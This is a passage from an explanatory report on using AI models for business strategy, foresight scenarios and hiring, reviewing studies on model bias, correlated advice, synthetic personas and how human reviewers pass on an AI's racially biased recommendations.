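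Dai, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be CEOs?*, tested more directly whether a model's decisions suit the company's situation. Five models, most of them small, moved money between the business units of fictitious companies in 13 scenarios. They scored 79 to 93 for plans that obeyed the rules, but only 58 to 70 for matching the plan's boldness to the company's condition. Each model ran each scenario only once. The researchers' own rules determined how bold a good plan should be, so the scores don't show which plans would have made money.

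Stronger models can use a company's details when a question requires it. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tested models on hundreds of questions from business-school cases in 18 disciplines and graded their answers against instructors' solutions. The leading models scored highly. A model that gave every company the same advice would have had trouble matching hundreds of these solutions, although a match doesn't prove that the strategy would have worked.

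### Mistakes in a problem with a known answer

Bias is easier to prove when researchers can calculate the best decision. Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, used a classic problem in which a seller has to order stock before knowing how much customers will buy. If unsold goods are worthless, the best order is the quantity that will cover demand with a probability of

(price − cost) / price

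Suppose the helmet company pays 200 kroner for a summer helmet and sells it for 800. The formula gives 600/800, or 0.75. If demand is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1,000, the company should order 750 helmets.

People tend to order too close to the average demand (here, 500), so they order too few units of high-margin products and too many of low-margin ones. They also chase demand, ordering more after a good month even when one month's sales don't predict the next. Liu and colleagues found the same ordering bias in GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B, a small model from Meta, and the models chased demand even more than people do.

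The cost of such a mistake can be modest. If the company ordered 600 helmets instead of 750, its expected profit would fall from 225,000 to 216,000 kroner, or by 4%. The three models are also old, and a current one would probably calculate the answer if it recognised the problem. Liu and colleagues suggest that prompts with explicit rules can limit the bias. That works for a problem with a formula, but there is no formula for deciding whether to enter Brazil.

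Managers often deal with such a problem by comparing it with an earlier one. *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (2025) compared people with GPT-4 and found that the model identified more of the valid analogies but also proposed more false ones, often because of superficial similarities. For example, a model might compare the helmet company with a Danish maker of children's bicycle seats that failed in Brazil. A firm that sold safety gear to motorcycle couriers in Mexico could be a better comparison, though it looks less similar. The paper recommends treating a model's analogies as candidates for people to sort through, especially before a major, irreversible investment.

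### Combining many evaluations

Some of a model's errors vary between answers, and averaging can remove those. In *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025) had AI models evaluate two sets of 60 business models (descriptions of how a company plans to make money), one generated by AI and the other from a competition. Individual evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but when the researchers combined evaluations from different AI models, prompts and assigned roles, the rankings tended to resemble those of human experts.

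Resembling experts is a weaker standard than being right, because models and experts may share the same misconceptions. Csaszar and colleagues compared models' rankings of Kickstarter projects with the real results and found almost no gain from combining models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual one. Adding GPT-5 Mini raised this to 0.77, an insignificant gain, and every larger group they tried did worse than Gemini alone.

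The two findings are compatible because the studies averaged different things. Doshi and colleagues combined single, inconsistent judgements, which removed a lot of noise. In the Kickstarter test, each model had already compared every project with the 29 others, once in each order. Those 58 comparisons per project would have averaged out most of the effects of order and chance, so combining Gemini with weaker models mostly added their errors to its ranking.

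To rely on one model, a company would still have to know in advance which one is best. Claude models ranked near the bottom in the Kickstarter test, although they were among the leaders on most common benchmarks. When Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test with 26 new projects, the models' rankings correlated only moderately with those from the first test (about 0.54). Combining several good models protects the company from relying solely on the worst of them, though the combination may not beat the best.

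How well someone ranks all the projects can also be a poor guide to how well they pick the few that matter most. The projects raised between $10 and $481,926, and most of the money went to a handful of them. The 346 managers' combined ranking was close to random, yet its top five projects raised 85% as much as the true top five. The best of the three investors ranked the projects more accurately, but the figure for their top five was only 50%. With so few large successes, luck could account for much of this difference.

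Repeating an evaluation and averaging the results cannot remove a bias present in every evaluation. *Bias In, Symbolic Compliance Out?* reports 26,000 evaluations in which GPT judged identical startup pitches with different founders' names, chosen to suggest gender and race. GPT did not systematically give lower scores to founders from underrepresented minorities. It avoided ranking them last, but this did not make them more likely to win. A company that checked only the average scores would miss this pattern.

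### Ten advisers who make the same mistakes

How much a company gains from asking several advisers depends on how similar their errors are. Suppose each of n advisers has errors with a variance of s², and the errors of any two advisers have a correlation of r. The error of their average estimate then has a variance of

s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For m independent advisers, the variance would be s²/m. Setting the two equal shows that the correlated group is worth

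m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent advisers. Ten advisers whose errors correlate at 0.6 are therefore worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.6), or about 1.6. Asking more of them hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

A correlation of 0.6 is realistic for closely related models. Csaszar and colleagues found that the rankings from different versions of GPT-5, apart from the smallest, correlated at between 0.80 and 0.97. Some of that agreement came from being right, since each version's ranking also had a correlation of about 0.7 with the actual result. A standard correction for this gives, at the lower end,

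(0.80 − 0.7²) / (1 − 0.7²) ≈ 0.61

and about 0.94 at the upper end. Ten such versions would be worth fewer than two independent advisers.

Models from different developers may be less alike, but they also share some mistakes. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* cites a test in which researchers selected the wrong judgements that one specialised model had made most confidently. Language models repeated the error in about 96% of their verdicts on the same cases. The figure for all errors is probably lower, because agreement is likely to be highest on confident errors.

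### When competitors get the same advice

If many companies rely on similar models, their decisions may become more similar, which researchers call homogenisation. Suppose ten helmet makers each face a decision that their adviser gets wrong 20% of the time. On average, two make a mistake, whether they use the same adviser or ten independent ones. But all ten would be wrong together about once in ten million cases with independent advisers, compared with one in five if they all follow the same model. Each company's own risk is unchanged, but a bank that lends to all ten faces a much bigger risk because its borrowers can all make the mistake at once.

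Good advice can lose its value when everybody follows it. Suppose companies selling premium helmets in Brazil can earn 100 million kroner a year between them, and each must spend 20 million a year to compete. If three companies enter, each makes about 13 million, but if ten enter, each loses 10 million. A model that recommends premium helmets to all ten could be right about customers and still lead every company into a loss.

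There is little evidence yet of how far this happens among real companies. The trendslop study shows that different models favour similar strategies, but it did not follow any company that acted on the advice. MIT Sloan Management Review's *GenAI Tools and Decision-Making* describes a study that comes closer. Managers who used ChatGPT to work on a problem about employee behaviour and working conditions were more likely to propose controlling employees than supporting them. A shared preference can therefore influence what managers propose. The preference for control was not a fashionable one, though, since management researchers have promoted human-centred approaches for decades.

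Companies were hiring the same consultants and reading the same business books long before ChatGPT. To show that AI makes strategies more alike, researchers would have to compare its advice with what human consultants tell the same companies.

Csaszar and colleagues expect that if every company can buy equally good predictions, those with better information and better questions will have the advantage. The helmet company could interview 200 delivery riders about what they would pay, giving its model information that no competitor's model has. The interviews would help only if the model's recommendation changed when the riders' answers favored a cheap helmet.

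## Whose futures AI describes: horizon scanning and scenarios

The helmet company can learn from interviews what delivery riders would pay today, but not whether Brazil will make them wear helmets in 2035. It can prepare for either outcome with a foresight exercise, and it can use a model at every step. But a model that draws mainly on English-language and Western sources may miss early signs of change in Brazil, or predict that events there will follow a European pattern.

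### The steps of a foresight exercise

A typical exercise has four steps.

| Step | What the team does | What a model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Collects early signs of change, such as a city's plan for new cycle lanes | Search for and summarise news, laws and research |
| Grouping | Sorts these signals into trends and picks the most important | Sort hundreds of items by theme |
| Writing scenarios | Describes how the present could turn into several different futures | Draft the stories and invent the people in them |
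| Testing plans | Checks how each plan would do in each future | Play customers, competitors or regulators |

Suppose the team decides that the two most important and least predictable questions are whether Brazil will make helmets compulsory for delivery riders and whether it will raise import duty. Two possible answers to each question give four scenarios. Importing cheap helmets might work only if duty stays low, while a local factory might earn a modest profit in all four. The team wants a plan that works in several scenarios, so it doesn't have to decide which one is most likely.

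Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*, summarise what makes a good scenario. It must be plausible (it could happen, even if it probably won't), internally consistent, relevant to the decision and challenging to what the organisation expects. The scenarios in a set should differ in structure instead of being variations on one story. In the best-known example, planners at the oil company Shell described several futures in the early 1970s, including one in which oil-producing countries restricted supply. When the 1973 oil embargo came, Shell's leaders had already thought through a disruption of that kind.

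Human workshops also have weaknesses. Abdelwahed and colleagues note that a workshop has time to consider only a few factors and usually produces three to five stories. Participants may favour familiar futures or stick too closely to their first assumption, and the evidence that scenario planning reduces such biases is mixed. A biased model could therefore still improve on a workshop.

An omission in the first step can carry through to the last. If the scan finds nothing about delivery riders, the scenarios will probably leave them out, and the team will never test its plan for a premium helmet against a future in which riders make up most of the market.

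### What foresight practitioners report

In mid-2025, the World Economic Forum and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed 167 foresight practitioners in 55 countries. Their report, *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), found that about two thirds used AI in their work. Of these, 69% used it for trend analysis, 63% for developing scenarios and 60% for scanning. Some also used it to invent personas (fictional people who represent a group) or to look for blind spots in their own thinking.

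Practitioners most often valued AI for saving time. Their most common worry was the quality and trustworthiness of its output, which made up 30% of the concerns they mentioned. Bias and data limits, including dependence on English-language, Western and historical data, made up 10%. Only 27% of the users said their organisation had formal ethical guidelines for this work.

The survey records opinions and does not measure bias. The 10% could mean that bias is uncommon or that people seldom notice it, since a missing source is harder to spot than a false statement. The respondents came from three professional foresight networks, so the percentages may not hold for managers who write scenarios once a year.

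### Which signals a model finds

*Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) provides measured evidence that supports the worry about sources. The study asked three search engines and four language models about 1,901 news events from the spring of 2025 in nine countries, including Brazil. It made 49,207 requests in total, varying the user's language and location.

The models returned a less diverse set of news sources than the search engines. For local users, local news was already a minority of search engine results, at 41.3%, and the models' share was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower, or roughly 30% to 38%. For other kinds of user, the models' share of domestic news was not consistently higher or lower than the search engines'. The result applies better to an analyst in São Paulo than to the helmet manager in Denmark.

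Kerche and colleagues counted whose websites the systems returned but did not check whether the answers were right. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested accuracy in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. Over 14 days in February 2026, they asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories in six languages. The four best chatbots got more than 90% right. Average accuracy was 79% in Hindi, compared with 89% to 91% in English, Arabic, French, Russian and Turkish. When answering Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

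The chatbots were about as accurate in four of the five other languages as in English. Part of the Hindi gap may also come from the test, because each question asked for a detail from one BBC article, and a chatbot that found a different, accurate article could still get the question wrong. On the other hand, the BBC is easy to find online. Suzgun and colleagues expect worse results for less prominent outlets, and a small Brazilian trade magazine would be one of those.

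The wording of an analyst's question can also create a false signal. Chatbots that got 88% to 96% of ordinary questions right got only 19% to 70% right when researchers added a false detail to the question. If the helmet analyst asks how riders' unions reacted to a new helmet law that doesn't exist, she may get a convincing account of their reaction. A model may then include this made-up reaction in a scenario.

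Models may also rate the signals they find differently depending on the country or company involved. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found consistently negative associations with non-Western countries and with companies from the Global South (broadly, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) in financial, humanitarian and legal tasks. Prompting in other languages did not remove these associations and sometimes strengthened them. A model with this bias could classify a Brazilian supplier's expansion as a risk and the same move by a German supplier as an opportunity, although nobody has shown this for horizon scanning.

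*The silicon gaze* (Kerche, Zook and Graham, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 20.3 million queries to ChatGPT. According to the University of Oxford's *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026), ChatGPT favoured wealthier, Western places when answering questions such as which country is safer. Desmarais (2026), writing for Euronews, identifies the model as 4o-mini, which is small and now old. Some of the questions, such as where people are more beautiful, have no right answer, so a ranking shows a preference but not an error. Such a preference still matters in a scenario, where a writer has to choose which city attracts investors and which has riots.

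### Which people act in a scenario

Suppose the team asks a model to play Ana, a 24-year-old delivery rider in Recife, and to react to a helmet that costs 300 kroner. The answer may sound like a real rider's and still be a poor guide to how riders in general would react.

*Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026) compared real people's ratings of how stimulating videos were with ratings from people simulated by two AI models, Gemini and Qwen. Real participants of different ages gave similar ratings, but both models gave higher ratings when simulating younger people. Real women gave higher ratings than real men, and both models understated that gap. When the researchers shuffled the personal profiles used in the simulation, its agreement with the real people fell from 0.14 to 0.02. The profiles therefore helped, but agreement was weak even with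 the right ones.

Differences within a group may disappear too. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) cites an earlier argument that prompts naming a single trait, such as a person's sex, produce only a few generic characters. According to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), assigning a model a persona can also amplify stereotypes.

An accurate average can hide this problem. Suppose five real riders would pay at most 100, 150, 200, 400 and 650 kroner for a helmet, an average of 300. Five simulated riders each say 300, so their average is right. At a price of 250 kroner, all five simulated riders would buy the helmet, but only two real riders would. At 400, the same two real riders would still buy it, but no simulated riders would. The company would choose the wrong price and never learn that there are two quite different groups of riders.

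*Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) likewise warns that a model which predicts a group's overall answers may not preserve the differences between individuals. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) aims only to reproduce the answers of whole groups, and it lists variety within groups and stereotyped predictions among the open problems.

Richer descriptions help to some extent. *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers* (2026) reviews studies in which psychological detail made personas vary more from one another, and life stories made them behave more consistently and more like real people. The team could describe Ana's debts, her family and her last accident. But if a model invents those details too, it may draw them from the same stereotype, so it would be safer to take them from interviews with real riders.

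### Which outcomes seem normal

A scenario depends on assumptions about how people usually behave, and models' assumptions lean towards some societies. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, on behalf of users from ten countries. Two other models scored the 840 answers from 1 (putting family and community first) to 5 (putting the individual first). Jeripity Venkata then compared the scores with attitudes recorded in the World Values Survey, a large international opinion survey.

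On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey suggested for the user's country. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points, while India's was 0.82. For Japan, the advice was 0.43 points less individualist than the survey suggested. The paper attributes this to outdated stereotypes of Japanese society.

Advice that hardly varies could also produce the Japanese result, because Japan had the highest survey score of the ten countries. If a model's advice scored 3.5 for everyone, it would be 1.5 points too individualist for a country at 2 and 0.5 points too collectivist for a country at 4. The models did adjust their advice when a user named a country, so stereotypes may still have played a part. The measure is also rough, because it compares a score for advice with people's answers to a related survey question, such as one on divorce.

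These were personal dilemmas rather than scenarios, so applying the finding to foresight is an inference, though a reasonable one. A model might assume that each Brazilian rider chooses his own helmet, without considering that a riders' association could buy thousands together. The models did not lean the same way in every dilemma, however. In the one about challenging a manager, they were more deferential than the survey suggested.

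The usual explanation is that models learn from mostly English text and from human raters in Western countries. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier test in which five GPT models expressed values close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, whatever culture the prompt specified. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) found the same pattern in models from the United States, Europe and China, and in a model built for Arabic speakers, which did not move towards Arab values. The paper suggests that the test itself, ten survey questions in English, contributes to the result. The cause is therefore uncertain, and a company can't assume that a model from another country will avoid this bias.

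### AI-written and human-written scenarios

In an early comparison, *Investigating the Perception of the Future in GPT-3, -3.5 and GPT-4* (Kozachek, 2023) found that experts could not reliably tell human scenarios from AI ones. The study used one-sentence scenarios about Europe, 1,080 from human reports and 1,080 from each model version, and had 42 experts judge a random sample of 20 without knowing the source. On average, the experts labelled human scenarios as human about 35% of the time and GPT-3 scenarios as human about 58% of the time. Random guessing would have produced similar rates for both, so the experts may have noticed a difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it, though 20 sentences are too few to be sure.

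The models' sentences were less varied than the human ones. The human set contained 4,002 different words and GPT-4's contained 2,261. Some of that gap is to be expected, because the human sentences came from 238 reports with many authors. The models also repeated themselves across dates, which is harder to excuse. Asked about ecology in 2030, 2040 and 2050, GPT-4 predicted each time that renewable hydrogen had become an important energy carrier, and GPT-3.5 gave the same sentence for all three years. These models are long out of date, and current models may not fail in this way.

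Evidence from fiction suggests that models still produce a narrow range of ideas. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) gave models prompts that people had already used to write stories, and found that the models' stories resembled one another more than the human ones did. Stories from the same model were the most alike. *Echoes in AI* (2025) explains why a reader can miss this. A single ending that a model writes for a Kafka story isn't copied from anyone and may look original, but the model's other endings are similarly conventional. Scenarios aren't short stories, but a team that asks one model for four futures has reason to check that they differ. Competitors that use the same model may also prepare for the same four futures, much as they may receive the same strategic advice.

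A larger comparison was partly favourable to AI. *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) applied the Futures Wheel to four AI products, including a talking toy and a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative. In this method, people ask what would follow from a change, then what would follow from that, usually for three rounds. Six copies of GPT-4.1 mini, each assigned a different attitude to AI, from alarmed to enthusiastic, worked through the wheel. So did 42 experts and 42 laypeople, some of whom could ask an AI for ideas.

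| Who produced the risks | Different risks per product |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 21 to 31 |
| Experts alone | 7 to 17 |
| Laypeople alone | 14 to 20 |
| Experts with AI | 23 to 32 |
| Laypeople with AI | 13 to 23 |

Expert raters, who did not know the source, judged 93% of the risks the AI identified to be systemic, meaning they could affect society at large. For people working alone, the share was between 12% and 43% in all but one case. The AI's risks also scored higher for novelty, at 2.6 to 3.0 out of 5, compared with 1 to 2.3 for most of those identified by people. The risks people identified seemed more likely and more severe.

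The count probably overstates the AI's range. Its list for a companion chatbot includes nearly the same risk three times, as a widespread decline in mental health, a deterioration in physical and mental health, and a rise in mental health emergencies, each of which burdens healthcare. The instructions also asked the AI for society-wide consequences, and its lists often use words such as "global" and "widespread", which may have led raters to call more of its risks systemic. Different groups of experts rated the AI's risks and the human ones, which further weakens the comparison.

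Seven specialists who reviewed the AI's lists still found them comprehensive, and one said that some of the risks were new to them. The specialists then added 19 risks of their own. One asked what would happen if a child told the toy about abuse and nobody else heard. Others pointed out that children might grieve when a company discontinued the toy, or that girls' enthusiasm for science might provoke a backlash in some cultures. These additions are more concrete than most of the AI's and make it clearer who would suffer. Fröhling and colleagues recommend using AI for breadth and people for judgement, which fits their results.

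The attitudes that the researchers assigned to the AI also affected the results. In a pilot without assigned attitudes, more than 90% of the consequences in the last round were risks. A company that simply asks a model what might happen in Brazil could get futures much gloomier than the evidence warrants, and a line in the prompt could change that.

Software can also produce scenarios without a language model. Abdelwahed and colleagues built a program that follows explicit rules about which events can lead to others and lists every outcome it can reach within a set number of events. Starting from data on six countries at the beginning of 2021, it produced eight scenarios, in which five of the 15 possible pairs of countries went to war. Three pairs did go to war over the next five years, all of them among those five. Someone who picked five pairs at random would include all three about 2%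 of the time. But the researchers could already have known about the wars when they wrote the rules, so the result doesn't show that the program would have found them in 2021. The program's advantage is that anyone can read its rules and see which countries and events they leave out.

A team can also use the model only for the writing. OPSI, the OECD's public-sector innovation unit, describes an experiment in which people did the analysis and a model turned their notes into readable scenarios. It calls the result "fast-food foresight" and warns readers to expect lower quality. This arrangement at least lets people choose the signals and the groups involved, although the model could still introduce assumptions when filling in the story.

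### When a scenario passes for a forecast

A forecast estimates what will probably happen, while a scenario explores what could happen. A model can blur the two by producing a detailed, consistent story and attaching a probability to it. Decision-makers may then treat the story as a prediction and stop discussing the alternatives.

Suppose a model gives the four Brazilian scenarios probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. If the board prepares only for the first, it has a 60% chance of being unprepared, even if the probabilities are correct. They may well be wrong, since a model can produce a figure for helmet laws in 2035 without any record of similar cases to base it on.

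The danger would be greatest in a nuclear crisis. Commanders who repeatedly see simulations of a rival's attack may start to see an unlikely attack as a normal thing to plan for, and then mistake an ambiguous military exercise for preparation for it. If they raise their alert level, the rival may feel threatened and do the same, and the simulation would have helped cause the crisis it described. This loop works through an opponent's reactions, so it could happen even if the model never learned anything new, unlike the loop in which AI learns people's biases and passes them back.

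Each step of this argument is plausible, but the experiments on automation bias support only the first, that people defer to a machine that sounds confident. They don't show that foresight teams confuse scenarios with forecasts or that AI simulations have made any real crisis worse. AI could also have the opposite effect. A model can generate alternatives that people in a tense meeting overlook, including ways to back down, and decision-makers who distrust it may slow down to question its reasoning.

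A fairly cheap experiment could test the business version of the argument. Researchers could give foresight teams the same four scenarios, varying whether they include probabilities and whether the named author is a person or an AI. They could then count the scenarios in which each team's plan could still work.

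## Choosing people: what recruiters do with racially biased recommendations

The helmet company's manager may also ask a model to rank applicants to run its Brazilian business. Nobody can check yet whether a scenario for 2035 leaves out the people who will matter, but bias in hiring is much easier to measure. Researchers can give two applicants the same education and work history and change only the name. If one kind of name does better over thousands of such pairs, the name must be the cause, although employers may be reacting to the social class it suggests as well as to race or sex.

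Economists have also tested human recruiters this way. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes two American experiments. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) found that employers in Boston and Chicago called back applicants with typically White names about 50% more often than those with typically Black names. Kline and colleagues (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points in favour of White names.

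Few other management decisions allow such a clean comparison. If a model recommends investing in Lisbon instead of Recife, nobody can tell how much of the advice comes from prejudice, because the cities differ in so many ways.

### How much of an AI's bias reaches the final choice

Suppose reviewers choose between two equally qualified applicants, one from group A and one from group B, and do this for 100 pairs. The AI recommends the applicant from group A in 90 of them. The reviewers follow the AI 80% of the time and otherwise choose evenly. Group A then wins

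0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82 pairs.

Without bias, group A would win 50. The AI gives it 40 more, and 32 of those remain after human review.

Three claims are easy to confuse here:

- The model is biased. It recommends group A 90 times out of 100 although the applicants are equally good.
- People pass the bias on. Group A wins 82 pairs with this AI, and would win 50 with a neutral one.
- The pair is more biased than people alone. This depends on what the reviewers would have done without AI.

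All three claims are true if the reviewers would have chosen evenly without the AI. But if they were so prejudiced that they would have picked group A 95 times, the same AI would reduce that to 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 95 = 91, so even this biased AI would make the result slightly fairer. A neutral AI would reduce it to 59.

### Which applicants current models prefer

Older tests found that AI favoured White applicants. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Wilson and Caliskan in which models preferred résumés with White-associated names over those with Black-associated names in 85% of tests. Because this is a share of tests, not of applicants, even a small preference could produce it if it were consistent.

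Many newer models favour Black applicants over White ones. Gao and colleagues gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applicants for real entry-level jobs and asked whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview. GPT-3.5, from 2023, recommended inviting White applicants 2.12 percentage points more often than Black ones, and men 1.92 points more often than women. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White applicants. Nine favoured Black applicants, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, though two of those results could easily be due to chance given how many models the researchers tested. Most of the newer models also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant preference by race or sex.

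Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first reversed the old bias and then reduced it. That is plausible, but the evidence for the old bias in this test comes only from GPT-3.5, the one model they tested that predates 2024. They also made the models answer with a single word, which is not how most managers would use them.

Longer, more realistic prompts can produce larger gaps. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which adding realistic job details led to gaps of up to 12 points in interview rates, in favour of Black and female applicants. Simple instructions not to discriminate did not prevent these gaps. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a test by Rozado that found a preference for women in nearly all of 22 models, across 70 professions.

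The direction of the bias can also depend on what the model is asked. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models rated women as more qualified than men with identical résumés and were up to three times as likely to hire them, but recommended paying them less. Some models offered women about 89 cents for every dollar they offered men.

Keita and colleagues found a smaller pay gap when they gave five models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama, male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. Every model, whether playing an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert, produced a higher average salary estimate for the male versions, by 1.0% to 2.8%. However, the male versions also contained words such as "decisive" and the female ones words such as "empathetic". With identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models playing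 an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing a senior expert. A company that checked only who got an interview could conclude that its model favoured women and miss the lower salary estimates.

Small differences in scores matter most near a cut-off. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), one model gave the same surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with names associated with Hispanic men and 85 with names associated with South Asian women. If a hospital interviewed everyone who scored at least 80, the surgeon would usually get an interview with the second set of names but not with the first.

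Evidence from hiring systems in use is rare because companies seldom share their data. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4 million real applications to 156 employers, all of which used algorithms from the same vendor. About 26% of applications from Black people and 15% of those from Asian people were for positions with adverse impact on their group, meaning a selection rate low enough to raise concerns under US employment law. *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds* (General, 2026) identifies the system as pymetrics and reports that about 29,000 more applications from Asian people would have advanced if each position had selected them at the same rate as its most successful racial group.

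Earlier audits had missed these gaps because they pooled all the positions. Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B advance for one job, and the reverse happens for another. If each group applies in equal numbers to both jobs, both groups have a 50% success rate overall, although each job's results strongly favour one of them. But name experiments compare applicants with matching qualifications, which Bommasani and colleagues could not do. Their figures prove unequal results, but are weaker evidence that the system treated equally good applicants differently.

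### The résumé-screening experiment

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people pass on an AI's racial bias by asking 528 people in the United States to choose applicants for interviews. The participants came from an online panel and did not need hiring experience. The 16 jobs ranged from computer systems analyst to housekeeper.

For each decision, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three applicants. Two applicants were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, with names and club memberships that signalled their race. These four were equally qualified. The fifth clearly lacked the right experience, which helped disguise the study's purpose and identify inattentive participants. GPT-4o wrote the work histories, and 40 other people rated them so that the researchers could use ones of similar quality.

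Participants first made a decision without AI, then made three more, in random order, with recommendations from a simulated AI that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on tests of three real models and reversed its direction for some participants. The severely biased AI recommended only White applicants or only non-White ones.

Anyone who avoided the unqualified applicant had to choose either two White men and one other applicant, or one White man and two others. The table shows how often the AI favoured White applicants and how often people chose a White majority.

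| AI's bias | Well-paid jobs: AI | Well-paid jobs: people | Low-paid jobs: AI | Low-paid jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Moderate, for White applicants | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderate, against them | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe, for White applicants | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Severe, against them | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

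People's choices did not differ significantly from the AI's recommendations when its bias was moderate, and people corrected the AI only slightly when the bias was severe. They would reach the 90.4% if they followed the AI about 81% of the time and otherwise chose evenly, almost the same as in the example with groups A and B. The experiment shows that people pass on an AI's bias. It also shows that the AI can make them much more biased than they would be alone, since participants without AI chose about evenly for well-paid jobs.

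The 90% figure, which Wilson and Caliskan (2025) also highlight in *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, needs careful interpretation. A White majority meant two of the three interviews, so White applicants' share could not exceed 67%. Their share of all interviews for well-paid jobs rose from 50% without AI to 63% with the severely biased AI. For an equally qualified non-White applicant, the chance of an interview fell from about 75% to 55%, which is still a large loss.

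The applicants' equal qualifications make the bias measurable, but they also make the AI's recommendations easy to accept. A participant who sees four equally good applicants needs some way to choose, and a recommendation is a reasonable tie-breaker. No single choice of a qualified man was a mistake, so this is not over-reliance. The harm appears only in the pattern across many decisions. The experiment does not show that people would reject a clearly better applicant because a biased AI recommended someone else.

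Participants also had little chance to see the pattern, because each made only one decision with the moderately biased AI, and nobody can tell from a single decision that an adviser favours White applicants three times out of four. This qualifies Wilson's remark, quoted in University of Washington (2025), that "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI’s biases."

Doubting the AI only partly protected people from its bias. When the AI was severely biased towards non-White applicants for well-paid jobs, even participants who rated its recommendations as poor were about 45 points less likely to choose a majority of White applicants. Participants who considered the recommendations unimportant mostly ignored a severe bias that matched common stereotypes, but their choices shifted by 49 points on average when the bias contradicted those stereotypes. Wilson and colleagues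 suggest that people recognise a stereotyped bias more easily. They had not planned these comparisons in detail, so the pattern needs confirmation.

The researchers' data cleaning may have slightly exaggerated how closely people followed the AI. They dropped 345 of 2,300 decisions because the participant had picked the unqualified applicant, whom the AI never recommended. Some of those participants may have ignored both the AI and the résumés.

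### Taking an implicit-bias test first

In half of the experiment's conditions, participants first took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task like the one Sim and colleagues used in their study of image generators. This version measured how readily people linked race with social status. Many employers use such tests in diversity training.

The University of Washington reports that bias dropped by 13% when people took the test first. These participants chose Black and Hispanic applicants for well-paid jobs about 13% more often, and Asian applicants for low-paid jobs about 13% less often. Their overall tendency to match race to the status of the job was significantly weaker, but none of the individual comparisons was significant, so the 13% figure is tentative.

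The result also concerns stereotypes about jobs, not resistance to AI. Wilson and colleagues report no significant evidence that the test changed how strongly people followed the recommendations, and people's scores did not help predict their choices. A company that used the test to protect its recruiters from a biased model would be relying on an effect that nobody has shown.

### Recruiters and bankers in Italy and Germany

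Professionals might be harder to sway than an online panel. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers, whom EU law requires for high-risk systems, correct a discriminatory AI. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany.

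The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they received money and decided how much to return. The professionals chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Those in human resources earned more if the person they hired had solved more sums, and the bankers earned more if their borrower had returned more money.

A third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a "fair" system that predicted performance from age, education, income and an interview score. The rest had a "generic" system that also used sex and nationality. It strongly favoured men and somewhat favoured Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

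The professionals were about as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one, so the warning made little difference. They seldom followed either. Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. If they picked each applicant equally often when they didn't follow the AI, they followed it in only 10% of cases. With such reviewers, group A in the earlier example would win 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 50 = 54 pairs instead of 82. The comparison is rough because the applicants in this experiment differed in ways other than sex and nationality.

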